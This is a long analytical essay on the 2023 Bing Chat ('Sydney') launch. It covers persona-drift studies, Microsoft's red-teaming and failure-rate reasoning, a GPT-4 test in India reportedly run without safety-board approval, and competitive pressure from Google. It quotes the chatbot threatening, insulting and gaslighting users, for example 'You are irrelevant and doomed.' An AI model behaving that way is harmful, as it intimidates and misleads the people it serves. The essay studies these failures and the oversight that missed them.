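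One result complicates the idea that a quarrel with a chatbot reinforces itself. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, but they acknowledge that the message itself depends on the conversation so far. A user is likely to write more sharply after a chatbot calls them a liar, so the quarrel can still escalate partly through the user's replies. The percentages may also partly reflect the topic, since a message from a therapy conversation usually reveals what kind of conversation it came from.

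Ko and Geiping tested attractors more directly. They had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model, and compared the style and content of the replies numerically. When models debated their own copies, the debates started out similar across models and then diverged, as each model's replies tended towards a characteristic range of style and content whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, some models, such as Claude Haiku, pulled their partners towards their own manner, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partner's.

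Ko and Geiping's main statistic is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies, and they treat any score above one as a sign of separation. But the score is above one even when two groups overlap completely, and two identical groups would score two. Four of the eight models scored below two. The plotted paths, and repeat runs that ended in similar places, are better evidence that where a conversation ends up depends partly on the model. This lends some support to the commenter who saw an attractor in Sydney, though none of these debates involved a person or a threat.

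Drift also occurs in other set-ups. Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, a model released five months after Bing Chat, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed coding sessions far longer than those of Lu and colleagues, including one with 1,242 turns, and found that drift was common in them too. The amount varied greatly among the 23 models tested, with average gaps from −0.15 (in effect no drift) to 0.83 on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully an assistant).

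These experiments show that models with far more modern training can leave their usual persona within 15 turns of a conversation that nobody designed as an attack. A hastily adapted model from 2022 was probably no steadier. The experiments cannot show why Bing Chat behaved as it did, because measuring a position on the Assistant Axis requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders do not have for the early GPT-4, and the conversations that Lu and colleagues ran had neither a metaprompt nor a search engine.

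### Could Microsoft have found the fault?

A tester can see that a chatbot threatens people without knowing why. So whether Microsoft could have found the fault depends on whether ordinary testing would have produced the behaviour, which depends on how often it occurred and in what kind of conversation.

Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same message can get a polite answer one day and a hostile one the next. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?*, a guide to testing AI systems by attacking them, recommends repeating tests for this reason. If a fraction *p* of sessions goes wrong, the chance that *n* sessions all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. A tester would therefore need about 300 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that appears in one session in a hundred, and about 300,000 if it appears in one in 100,000.

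Nobody has published Bing Chat's real failure rates, but the low figure could only apply to ordinary searches. The rate must have been far higher in long or argumentative conversations, because several reporters independently got strange or hostile replies within ten days. In the LessWrong thread, one person reported a defensive reply to a harmless question about ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) after about four interactions. Another had used the chatbot for about a week, mostly for searching, and had seen one such episode. Both chose to post, so they are not a fair sample. Even so, a few dozen testers who talked to Bing Chat for an hour each would very probably have seen the Sydney persona if they had corrected its mistakes, asked about its rules and refused to change their minds.

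Microsoft could also test conversations in bulk. It described a system in which one AI program played the user in conversations with Bing Chat and GPT-4 labelled the results for harmful content. It is unclear from the description how much of this was running before 7 February. Hanna Wallach led research on harmful content for Bing Chat, and the examples she gave on a Microsoft Research podcast concerned stereotypes and demeaning remarks about groups of people. A simulated user who contradicts the chatbot for 20 turns would have been no harder to build, but someone would have had to think of testing for that.

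Apparently nobody did. Parakhin wrote that "this angle of attack was a genuine surprise" and that his team had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual concerns of responsible AI. He may well have been sincere, but the problem could still have been easy to find. People in 2022 could not have explained persona drift as Lu and colleagues later did, but they knew that users could get a chatbot to produce abuse. Microsoft knew this particularly well because it had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users manipulated it into making racist statements.

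Microsoft has a better defence for the problems involving search. Before the launch there were no articles about Sydney's threats for the model to find, and no crowd of users trying to reproduce them. Testers could have exposed the basic weakness by planting a web page that criticised the chatbot and then asking it about the page's author, but they could hardly have reproduced two weeks of worldwide publicity. Real use was also the only way to learn how often ordinary customers would run into trouble. Microsoft was right that this part of the work "can't be done solely in the lab", but lab testing could have revealed the hostility itself and the drift in long sessions.

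The time Microsoft would have needed to deal with the fault depends on its cause. If the model lacked human-feedback training, a proper repair would have meant collecting ratings of long, difficult conversations and retraining the model, which would probably have taken weeks or months. Microsoft added a limit on session length ten days after launch, under pressure, but it could have included one from the first day without delaying the launch.

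## What did Microsoft know before the launch?

At least one user found the fault before any reporter did and told Microsoft publicly. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost eleven weeks before the Bing launch, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, started a thread on Microsoft's support forum. Its title, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, was "this AI chatbot “Sidney” is misbehaving".

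### The complaints from India

The chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. In replies quoted by Mollman, when warned that Gupta might report it, it said "You cannot report me to anyone", then added "You are irrelevant and doomed." It called the idea of sharing screenshots "a futile and desperate attempt". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another reply: "I do not need or want your feedback."

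Windows Central pointed out that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, so some of the escalation may have come from the user. A second exchange in the thread, dated 5 December, looks more like ordinary use. In *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, Al-Sibai described a user arguing with the chatbot about whether Elon Musk owned Twitter, which he had bought that October. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still chief executive, and when the user objected, it accused the user of spreading disinformation. In the *Avatar* quarrel ten weeks later, the chatbot also gave an out-of-date answer and responded to the user's correction with an accusation.

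Neither Mollman nor Al-Sibai could verify the transcripts. The date of the thread is the best reason to believe them. By late February 2023 anyone could have imitated Sydney, but a hoaxer in November 2022 would have had to invent the same insults and stubbornness three months before users in other countries reported them. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, wrote that he had suspected a hoax until he traced the thread to Microsoft's website. The forum has since gone offline, though Willison noted in July 2025 that an archived copy remained.

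Ben Schmidt, of the data-mapping company Nomic, found the thread before Marcus did. He thought Microsoft had tried the chatbot in Indonesia as well as India. Microsoft's press statements named only India, but Mikhail Parakhin's remark that Sydney had run "in several markets" fits Schmidt's account.

### Did anyone responsible read them?

The Microsoft representative who answered on the forum did not recognise the product. "I'm not quite sure I understand your post," she wrote, and asked whether it was about Bing. Matsakis, who reported this for Semafor, also quoted another user in the thread who thought Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Microsoft was showing Sydney to only some users, and it seems nobody had told the support staff what it was or where to send complaints.

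Parakhin, whose division ran Bing, wrote in February 2023 that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed a few complaints when it analysed the feedback. This implies that the team did analyse feedback from the tests, and that these complaints either never entered the analysis or did not stand out in it. One of Marcus's readers found a 2021 post on the forum about a Bing chatbot called Sydney. The forum was therefore a reasonable place to look, since people had been discussing the tests there for about a year before Gupta did.

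No published evidence shows that anyone who could have delayed the launch had read the thread. Parakhin may well have believed that nobody had complained, but at least two complaints did not reach him, so hearing of none was no reason for reassurance. Microsoft also did not need to wait for complaints. It ran the service, and its engineers could presumably have read the test conversations or searched them for words like "doomed".

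When reporters asked about the thread, Microsoft neither confirmed nor disputed the replies in it. It gave Mollman no comment on Gupta's exchange and referred him to the blog post in which Jordi Ribas blamed very long sessions for an unintended tone. It sent other outlets versions of its statement that Sydney was based on "earlier models". One version dated the start of testing to "late 2020" and another to "more than a year ago". In each version, Microsoft also claimed that insights from the tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing. Microsoft was claiming to have learned from the tests while the executive in charge was saying that this problem had never come up in them. Both claims can be true if the lessons concerned accuracy or page design, but then the tests had taught Microsoft little about the chatbot's tone.

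Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Kevin Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But the Indian test had exposed the fault outside the lab. Microsoft had released an experimental chatbot to the public in a limited market, as iterative deployment recommends, and then failed to get the report from its support forum to its engineers. This objection damages Microsoft's defence more than the argument that lab testing would have been enough, because it accepts Scott's premise. If only real users can find a fault, Microsoft needed a way to hear from them.

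Daniel Rubino, the editor of Windows Central, concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but she was less forgiving about the general risk. She cited Microsoft's own Tay and a chatbot trained on scientific papers, which Meta had recently withdrawn after it produced, among other things, a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Scott had described Tay as a turning point, after which Microsoft "had to go solve all of these problems".

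On this evidence, Microsoft had received a report of the fault, but the people who decided to launch probably did not know about it. The fault was therefore readily discoverable rather than known, which still meets the first part of the definition of a rushed launch.

### The rules Microsoft had set itself

Microsoft had written rules meant to prevent this kind of surprise. In June 2022 it published its Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page document on how its product teams should apply the company's AI principles. The Standard requires teams to describe a system's potential harms and misuses in an Impact Assessment, and to tell the people affected what the system can and cannot do. Matsakis thought Microsoft had not been open enough, because it did not at first disclose the test in India or what users there had reported.

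Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in a blog post that researchers, policy experts and engineers had "joined forces to study the potential harms" of the technology behind the chatbot, and that much of the work "was without precedent". *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, gave a fuller account. Microsoft wrote that it had first worked with OpenAI on "extensive red teaming", or testing by attack, of the model. A team of experts from several disciplines then conducted "numerous rounds" of red teaming on Bing Chat itself before the February preview. Microsoft added that other testers, who were not trying to break anything, had "extensively probed" the product for risks in everyday use.

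That last claim is the hardest to reconcile with what happened. A user asked for cinema times and corrected a wrong date, which is everyday use, and the chatbot demanded an apology. Perhaps the testers never disagreed with the chatbot for long enough to see this behaviour. Or they may have seen some rudeness and thought it too minor to report, or reported it to superiors who judged it acceptable. Parakhin's surprise makes the first explanation more likely. Microsoft did not publish the number of sessions, how long they lasted or what the testers found, so outsiders cannot be confident which explanation is right.

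The company had also developed new measurements for "jailbreaks, harmful content, and ungrounded content". A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to ignore its rules, and ungrounded content is an answer that the search results do not support. A threat might count as harmful content, but the measurements for jailbreaks and harmful content could both miss a chatbot that insists the year is 2022 or that a man does not love his wife. The measurement for ungrounded content might miss these statements too, especially the one about the man's feelings, which no one could check against a web page.

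Microsoft's document is an uncertain record of what was in place on 7 February. The company wrote it eight months later, for a government that was considering how to regulate AI, and its list of precautions for Bing Chat mixes early measures with later ones, such as the session limit, which Microsoft added only after the failures. Microsoft also wrote that it was "implementing processes" to ensure that its AI Red Team, which had existed since 2018 and was independent of the product groups, consistently tested high-risk generative AI products. This wording suggests that independent red-teaming of every such product was still a goal in October 2023, and it doesn't establish who tested Bing Chat.

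### The Deployment Safety Board

The Responsible AI Standard applied only within Microsoft. For the most powerful models, Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the safety board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them. Models that crossed agreed capability thresholds needed a review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". For that review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then separately reviewed the product built on the model, where it could check whether additions such as filters worked. A chatbot running on GPT-4 should therefore have gone through both reviews.

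Microsoft also wrote that the companies had "exercised this review process" for several models, "including GPT-4", but did not say when. GPT-4 reached people outside the two companies first in the disputed Indian test of 2022, then in the Bing preview of February 2023 and finally in OpenAI's own release that March. Microsoft's statement would be true if a review had preceded any one of these, so it does not show whether the board had approved the others.

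### The disputed test

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, raised the Indian test in The New York Times in June 2024, when he and other insiders accused the company of racing recklessly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it his only specific complaint in the article. In its unsympathetic summary, "some employees believed" that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. At that point the claim was a former employee's report of what colleagues believed.

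Others have since supported this account. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an excerpt from her book on OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reached the same conclusion in The New Yorker in April 2026, after conducting more than 100 interviews and studying internal documents. A month later Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified to it in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

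Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, placed the confirmation after The New Yorker published its article, but this order rests on one short news item, and the confirmation may be older. Microsoft is reported to have conceded only that the test used GPT-4, not that it lacked the board's clearance.

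The reversal also matters for Gupta's complaint. Microsoft's phrase "earlier models" had implied to reporters that the rude chatbots in India and America were different systems. That conclusion is much weaker if at least part of the Indian test ran on GPT-4. Nobody has established which model wrote the replies to Gupta, but the thread dates from the year of the GPT-4 test, and Warren's sources had noticed that Sydney acquired far more personality late that year. Gupta was quite possibly complaining about an early version of the product that Microsoft launched eleven weeks later.

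The accounts assign blame differently. In Farrow and Marantz's version, as Madhyamam relates it, OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Campbell put more of the responsibility on OpenAI, her former employer. She testified that launching test versions in India without initial approval showed that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Both versions could be true if OpenAI objected beforehand and did nothing afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher quoted in The New Yorker, remembered something like that and described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

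It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Hagey reported that chief executive Sam Altman had failed to tell his directors about it, which implies that he knew. Madhyamam wrote that nobody had disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time, which cannot be right if "leadership" includes whoever advised Microsoft against it. Most likely, some staff knew but the directors did not. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard of the test informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counted the Indian deployment among the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

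These accounts are not fully independent. The named witnesses all come from OpenAI, and several had fallen out with its management. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reported that Musk's lawyers had called Campbell. Hagey and The New Yorker may also have relied on some of the same former directors. Nobody from Microsoft has publicly described how the company decided to run the test. Still, the central claim has survived two years of scrutiny, including sworn testimony, while Microsoft has had to withdraw the one specific denial it is known to have made. The test very probably went ahead without the board's clearance.

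The published rule would give Microsoft little support if it argued that a small experiment was not a "release" and so did not need clearance. The rule covers both a model's first release and its later deployment in products, and the chatbot's users in India were ordinary members of the public. They may have seen a notice that the chat was experimental, but Madhyamam reported that they did not know they were using GPT-4.

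Campbell told the court that the model itself did not present a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent set by the omission, because OpenAI needed safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably" by the time the technology became more powerful. Her assessment of the risk is more believable because it did not help the side that had called her. It also agrees with the record of the following February, when Bing Chat upset people without doing them any serious injury. A review might still have been useful, because staff preparing documents for the board would have had to write down what the test was for and what could go wrong, and someone might have asked who was going to read the complaints.

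### Did the February launch skip review too?

Retellings often conflate the Indian test with the February launch. Platformer's summary of Kokotajlo's complaint, for instance, mentions Bing but not India, so a reader could easily think it refers to the February chatbot that threatened Marvin von Hagen. Hagey, Farrow and Marantz, and Campbell were all describing the test in India, and none of them is reported to have claimed that the February preview avoided the Deployment Safety Board.

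Some evidence suggests that the joint board had begun considering GPT-4 by then. Hagey reported that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. This was presumably at the end of the year, a few weeks before the Bing launch, because OpenAI had first shown Microsoft the model that summer. The account shows that the joint board was considering GPT-4 and did not approve everything put before it. Reports of Campbell's testimony also suggest that the board evaluated the model after Microsoft deployed it. Courthouse News reported that the Indian versions had lacked "initial" approval, and TechCrunch reported that Microsoft had deployed the model "before" the board evaluated it.

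The board probably reviewed GPT-4 in some form before February, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. It is less clear whether anyone on the board examined Bing Chat as users would encounter it, with the metaprompt, search results and unlimited session length. Microsoft described that as the job of its separate product review. If the board looked mainly for dangerous capabilities, it could have properly approved the model without learning how the chatbot behaved after a user had argued with it for an hour.

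Microsoft seems to have bypassed a check for the Indian test. If the February launch did pass both reviews, Sydney must have a different explanation. The reviewers may have found nothing because they had not asked the right questions or had not heard about Gupta's thread. More reviews of the same kind would not have corrected that.

Microsoft received one warning that was plainly about the product. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's team had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. The team reportedly warned that releasing a chatbot on an unfinished model too early was risky, and that reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time. The word "ignored" in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat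 service* may be too strong, since Microsoft could have listened to the warning, added some safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The warning may be the same advice that The New Yorker later described in connection with India, or OpenAI may have objected twice. OpenAI also had an interest in having Microsoft blamed once Sydney was notorious. But if the Journal's report is accurate, Microsoft's ignorance of the forum thread matters much less, because OpenAI, which built the model, had told Microsoft to expect strange replies and had said that fixing them would take time.

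## Did competition with Google set the launch date?

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard, even though OpenAI had reportedly asked for more time. The obvious explanation, that Microsoft hurried to get ahead of Google and the hurry produced Sydney, needs separate evidence for each of three claims: Microsoft felt pressure from competitors, the pressure made it launch earlier than it had planned, and the earlier date caused the failures. Proof that Microsoft moved the date because of Google would not show that Bing Chat would have behaved better if it had launched three weeks later.

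### The pressure on Microsoft

The most quoted evidence comes from an interview Satya Nadella gave The Verge a few hours after presenting the new Bing. In *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, Patel asked him whether the launch would change Microsoft's relationship with Google. Nadella said he admired Google, called it "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and hoped it would now "come out and show that they can dance". He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

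By then Microsoft had already launched, so the remark is evidence of what Nadella wanted from the launch. He sounds more intent on alarming Google than alarmed by it. Later in the interview, he said that Bing was already profitable with a very small share of the market, so each new user would add to its profit, while Google would have to defend every user it had. He called this a rare chance to "start a new race". Bing's revenue was then about $11 billion a year, a figure Patel suggested and Nadella accepted as roughly right. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in another $2 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

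When Patel asked Nadella how he had known the product was ready, Nadella described first trying OpenAI's new model in the summer of 2022. He had asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English, and had decided that it would change search. His answer explains when he saw the opportunity, but it does not establish when Bing Chat became fit for public use.

Executives' private remarks are better evidence of pressure inside the company. In October 2022 Microsoft cut its ethics and society team to about seven people. The team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, had about 30 people at its peak in 2020. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the cut to the team in a meeting, according to audio obtained by Platformer. He said the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "very very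 high" to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because "the pressures remain the same".

Montgomery was speaking a month or more before ChatGPT came out and about four months before Google announced Bard, so neither product can explain what he described. In the published extracts, he named his bosses, not competitors, as the source of the pressure. But members of the team told Platformer that Microsoft's leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as they focused on shipping AI tools faster than rivals. Confino (2024) reported in Fortune that as early as 2019 Scott had sent Nadella and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates a four-page email about OpenAI, saying that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI that year.

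Sam Schillace, another technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at such a time about problems the company could fix later, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (April 2023). He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run because it started first, and that its lead is sometimes "measured in weeks".

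Schillace sent the email in March 2023, so it cannot have influenced the February launch, and the newspaper did not connect it specifically to Bing Chat. Sydney had been in the news only weeks before, yet at least one senior person at Microsoft had evidently not concluded that the company should slow down. Schillace's theory did not work out well for Bing, which reached the public six weeks before Bard. By the end of 2023, Nadella was describing his challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

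Microsoft was also competing with OpenAI, its own partner. *The Awkward Partnership Leading the AI Boom* (Dotan and Seetharaman, Wall Street Journal, June 2023) reported that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would take attention away from the new Bing, although some people thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. The New York Times, drawing on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google, found that ChatGPT's success had made both companies more willing to take risks with their ethical guidelines.

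Microsoft felt competitive pressure, but much of it existed before Bard, and some came from its partner, OpenAI. Microsoft was also ambitious. Race dynamics depend on fear of a rival, whereas Nadella's interview suggests that Microsoft saw an opportunity to challenge Google. The difference matters for preventing such launches, because reassuring a company about its rivals' plans may calm its fears but will not make it give up an opportunity.

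### From late February to 7 February

The evidence that Microsoft moved the date comes from Warren, whose sources told him that the company had planned to announce the new Bing at an event in late February but brought the event forward by a couple of weeks to counter Bard. The table lists this change with the other events that bear on the timing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 2022 | Microsoft ethicists and other staff write down concerns about a planned chatbot |
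| Summer 2022 | OpenAI shows Microsoft its next model |
| October 2022 | Montgomery describes pressure to move at "very high speed" |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI reportedly advises Microsoft to slow down |
| Early February 2023 | The new Bing's interface leaks |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents Bing Chat and opens the preview |
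| 8 February 2023 | Google gives a livestreamed presentation on its AI products |
| Late February 2023 | Microsoft's original date for the event, according to Warren's sources |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft confirms that Bing was using it |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to some users |

The order of events over the three days in February does not show which company was reacting to the other. Microsoft could hardly have moved its event by two weeks in reply to an announcement made the day before, so if Warren's sources were right, it must have known or guessed what Google was planning. Google may equally have heard about Microsoft's event and published its own news a day earlier, and both could have happened. Google came off worse. Fortune (2023) reported that a factual error by Bard had marred Google's presentation and that the company lost $100 billion in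 market value afterwards.

Warren has covered Microsoft for many years, and his account fits the calendar, but it is one outlet's report from unnamed sources, and he did not explain how they knew. The same article also reports that screenshots of the new Bing had leaked a few days before the announcement, which would have given Microsoft another reason to announce it quickly. But a leak so close to the event is more likely to have confirmed a new date than to have caused it, because Microsoft would have needed time to bring reporters and OpenAI's chief executive to its campus. Microsoft probably did move the date because of Google, by two to three weeks.

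Warren's sources described the date of Microsoft's event, not necessarily the date of the release. Microsoft could have competed with Google for attention in the first week of February with an announcement alone. Google announced Bard on 6 February but did not open it to the public until 21 March. Microsoft could likewise have shown Bing Chat to reporters on 7 February and admitted users some weeks later. It may always have meant to open the preview on the day of the event, in which case both dates moved together. Even so, Microsoft chose to give members of the public access that week, and Google's announcement did not oblige it to.

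### Evidence that Microsoft did not rush

Microsoft's engineers first saw the new model about seven months before Bing Chat launched, and the plan for a chatbot was older. According to The New York Times, Microsoft staff were writing about the technology behind "a planned chatbot" in about May 2022, ten months before Google released Bard. After the summer, Nadella pushed every product team to adopt AI. A change of two or three weeks is small against that schedule, less than a tenth of the seven months between the engineers' first look at the model and the launch.

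Both companies also told The New York Times that they had limited the first release of their chatbots and built filters to catch hate speech and other obvious harms. Microsoft's limit was the waitlist. It could have opened Bing Chat to every Bing user on the first day, so the waitlist suggests that speed was not its only concern. But the waitlist restricted the launch less than one might expect of a "preview", since Microsoft let in a million people in about two weeks.

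The strongest evidence that Microsoft took care is the size of its responsible-AI staff, which by 2022 included nearly 350 programmers, lawyers and policy specialists. Its responsible-AI division was among the first groups in the company to receive GPT-4, and specialists there tried to get it to produce such things as bomb-making instructions. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told The New York Times that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Even after the October cuts, the remaining members of the ethics and society team attended daily meetings with the engineers building the chatbot. In December Montgomery wrote to them that their work was still vital.

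But five other current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its responsible-AI guidelines. Three people involved in the chatbot said that ethics specialists had asked what data OpenAI used to build its systems and got no answer, though Crampton replied that key people had access to the training data. Some staff argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gave false answers. Microsoft replied that connecting the model to Bing's search results made it more accurate.

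In 2022 the ethics and society team wrote a memo about an earlier product, Bing Image Creator, which used another OpenAI system to make pictures from written descriptions. The team had found that a prompt containing little more than an artist's name could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's real work to people who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries in October. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo. If the employees are right, Microsoft was willing to launch over the objections of its own specialists months before Google had announced anything.

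The specialists who worked on Bing Chat do not seem to have predicted Sydney either. The concerns from May 2022 were that chatbots could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and erode the shared facts society depends on. After the launch, the team recorded that users might become dependent on Bing Chat, believe its errors or mistake it for a human, since it called itself "I" and used emoji. These are serious problems, and mistaking it for a human bears on how a vulnerable person might have taken a declaration of love. But nobody is reported to have warned that the chatbot would threaten its users. The involvement of so many specialists is evidence that Microsoft did not abandon caution to beat Google. Haste is also less likely to explain why they missed the fault, since they had months to find it.

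### What a few more weeks could have changed

Microsoft originally planned to launch Bing Chat on 28 February. Keeping that date would have given it three more weeks, but whether the product would have been any different depends on how Microsoft would have used them.

Microsoft could have limited the length of conversations, rewritten the metaprompt and asked a few dozen testers to argue with the chatbot for an hour each. It could have done all of this within three weeks, and most of it within three days.

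But by the same calculation, more time might have made no difference. Microsoft had already tested the product for months and had either not tried this kind of conversation or not taken the results seriously. Another three weeks of similar tests would probably have ended the same way. The delay also would not have brought in the complaints from India, which the Bing team had already missed for more than two months. A short delay would have helped only if somebody at Microsoft had been looking for this particular problem.

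Retraining the model takes time, and OpenAI's warning, as Dotan and Seetharaman reported it, concerned a version of GPT-4 that had not had more training. They dated the warning to early 2023, and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* also placed it "earlier this year". If that is right, the warning was probably separate from the advice OpenAI reportedly gave about the Indian test, which had begun in 2022. It would also have come a month or so at most before the launch, leaving Microsoft to postpone, admit fewer people or carry on.

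The sources for the warning are unnamed, and OpenAI showed no such doubts in public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on stage with Nadella on 7 February. He would presumably have stayed away if he had thought the product dangerous, though he may have disagreed with his own staff, or lost the argument and attended out of courtesy.

It is hard to say how much training Bing Chat still needed. On the day of the launch, Nadella told Patel that Microsoft was using human judgement to train the model "to be aligned with human feedback". At some stage, hundreds of workers compared pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4 so that the company could adjust the model to their preferences. This counts against the conjecture that Bing Chat had no training of this kind, but it is unclear how much Microsoft had finished by February or whether the workers ever argued with the model at length.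 Three more weeks would have allowed some more training if it was under way, but would probably not have turned Sydney into something like ChatGPT.

Keeping the original date would therefore most probably have led to the same headlines in March. Companies often try a new product on large numbers of their own staff just before a launch. Nobody has reported that Microsoft planned such a trial for mid-February and cancelled it, but if it did, the earlier launch could have eliminated the only test that resembled real use, which could change this judgement.

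Competition may still have caused harm earlier. Montgomery described a demand for speed in October, and a company with no hope of taking users from Google might have spent the winter testing long conversations or waited until OpenAI had finished GPT-4. This argument is more plausible than the one about Bard but much harder to test, because there was never a later, unhurried launch date to compare with the real one. The sources establish only that Microsoft's leaders wanted to move fast and that some staff thought the company was neglecting its own rules.

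### The months that OpenAI spent on GPT-4

OpenAI's statements give a rough measure of how early Bing Chat was. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it said it had spent six months aligning the model, that is, training and adjusting it to behave as intended. According to the system card, a document on the model's risks published at the same time, initial training ended in August 2022. In the card, OpenAI also warned that racing between AI developers could lower safety standards, and gave this as one of the reasons it had taken so long.

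Millions of people had already used an early version of the powerful model in Bing by then, although these documents, taken alone, describe a company that held it back for months while making it safer. When Patel asked on 7 February whether the model was GPT-4, Nadella told him to let Altman "talk about his numbers" at the right time.

OpenAI's claim of six months' work before release is accurate if "release" means release under OpenAI's own name, but it is misleading about how long the public had to wait. If the six months ended in mid-March, they began in mid-September, and about five of them had passed when Microsoft opened the preview. At first, then, Bing's users cannot have benefited from whatever OpenAI did in the last five weeks. They may have missed far more, since Microsoft had received the model in the summer and adapted it separately, and neither company has published which version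 Microsoft used.

By early March, millions of members of the public had used GPT-4 through the Bing preview, and neither company had told them which model they were testing. One could still defend OpenAI by treating the preview as a deliberate stage of testing between the laboratory and the full release, which iterative deployment would allow. Even then, the claim that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back to avoid encouraging a race would be weak, because the model was already the main attraction of a product whose launch Nadella had used to challenge Google.

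The release of GPT-4 also suggests that competition with Bard explains only part of the haste. The finished model did not produce a run of threats in ChatGPT, so a Bing Chat built on it might have avoided its worst problems, if OpenAI had agreed to share it and Microsoft's own additions had not brought them back. Microsoft would have had to wait five weeks beyond 7 February to launch with the finished model. Its original date in late February was already at least two weeks too early, so Bard can explain at most three of those five weeks.

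## What did Microsoft do once the failures were public?

Microsoft restricted Bing Chat but kept it running and continued to admit new users. It had withdrawn its 2016 chatbot, Tay, within a day. Patch-and-continue is a fair name for the Bing Chat policy. Whether it was reasonable depends on how much the patches fixed and how many people Microsoft admitted before it knew the fixes worked.

### The limits of 17 February

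Microsoft first responded in a blog post on 15 February, whichyielded no limit on chats and in which it blamed long sessions and users' tone. It thanked people for testing the chatbot so thoroughly, mentioning "a few 2 hour chat sessions", and said it might add a tool for clearing the conversation and a setting for more precise or more creative answers. It also planned to give the model four times as much material from search results when people asked for figures, such as those in financial reports. This was a sensible response to the errors in the launch demonstration, but it did not address the chatbot's threats.

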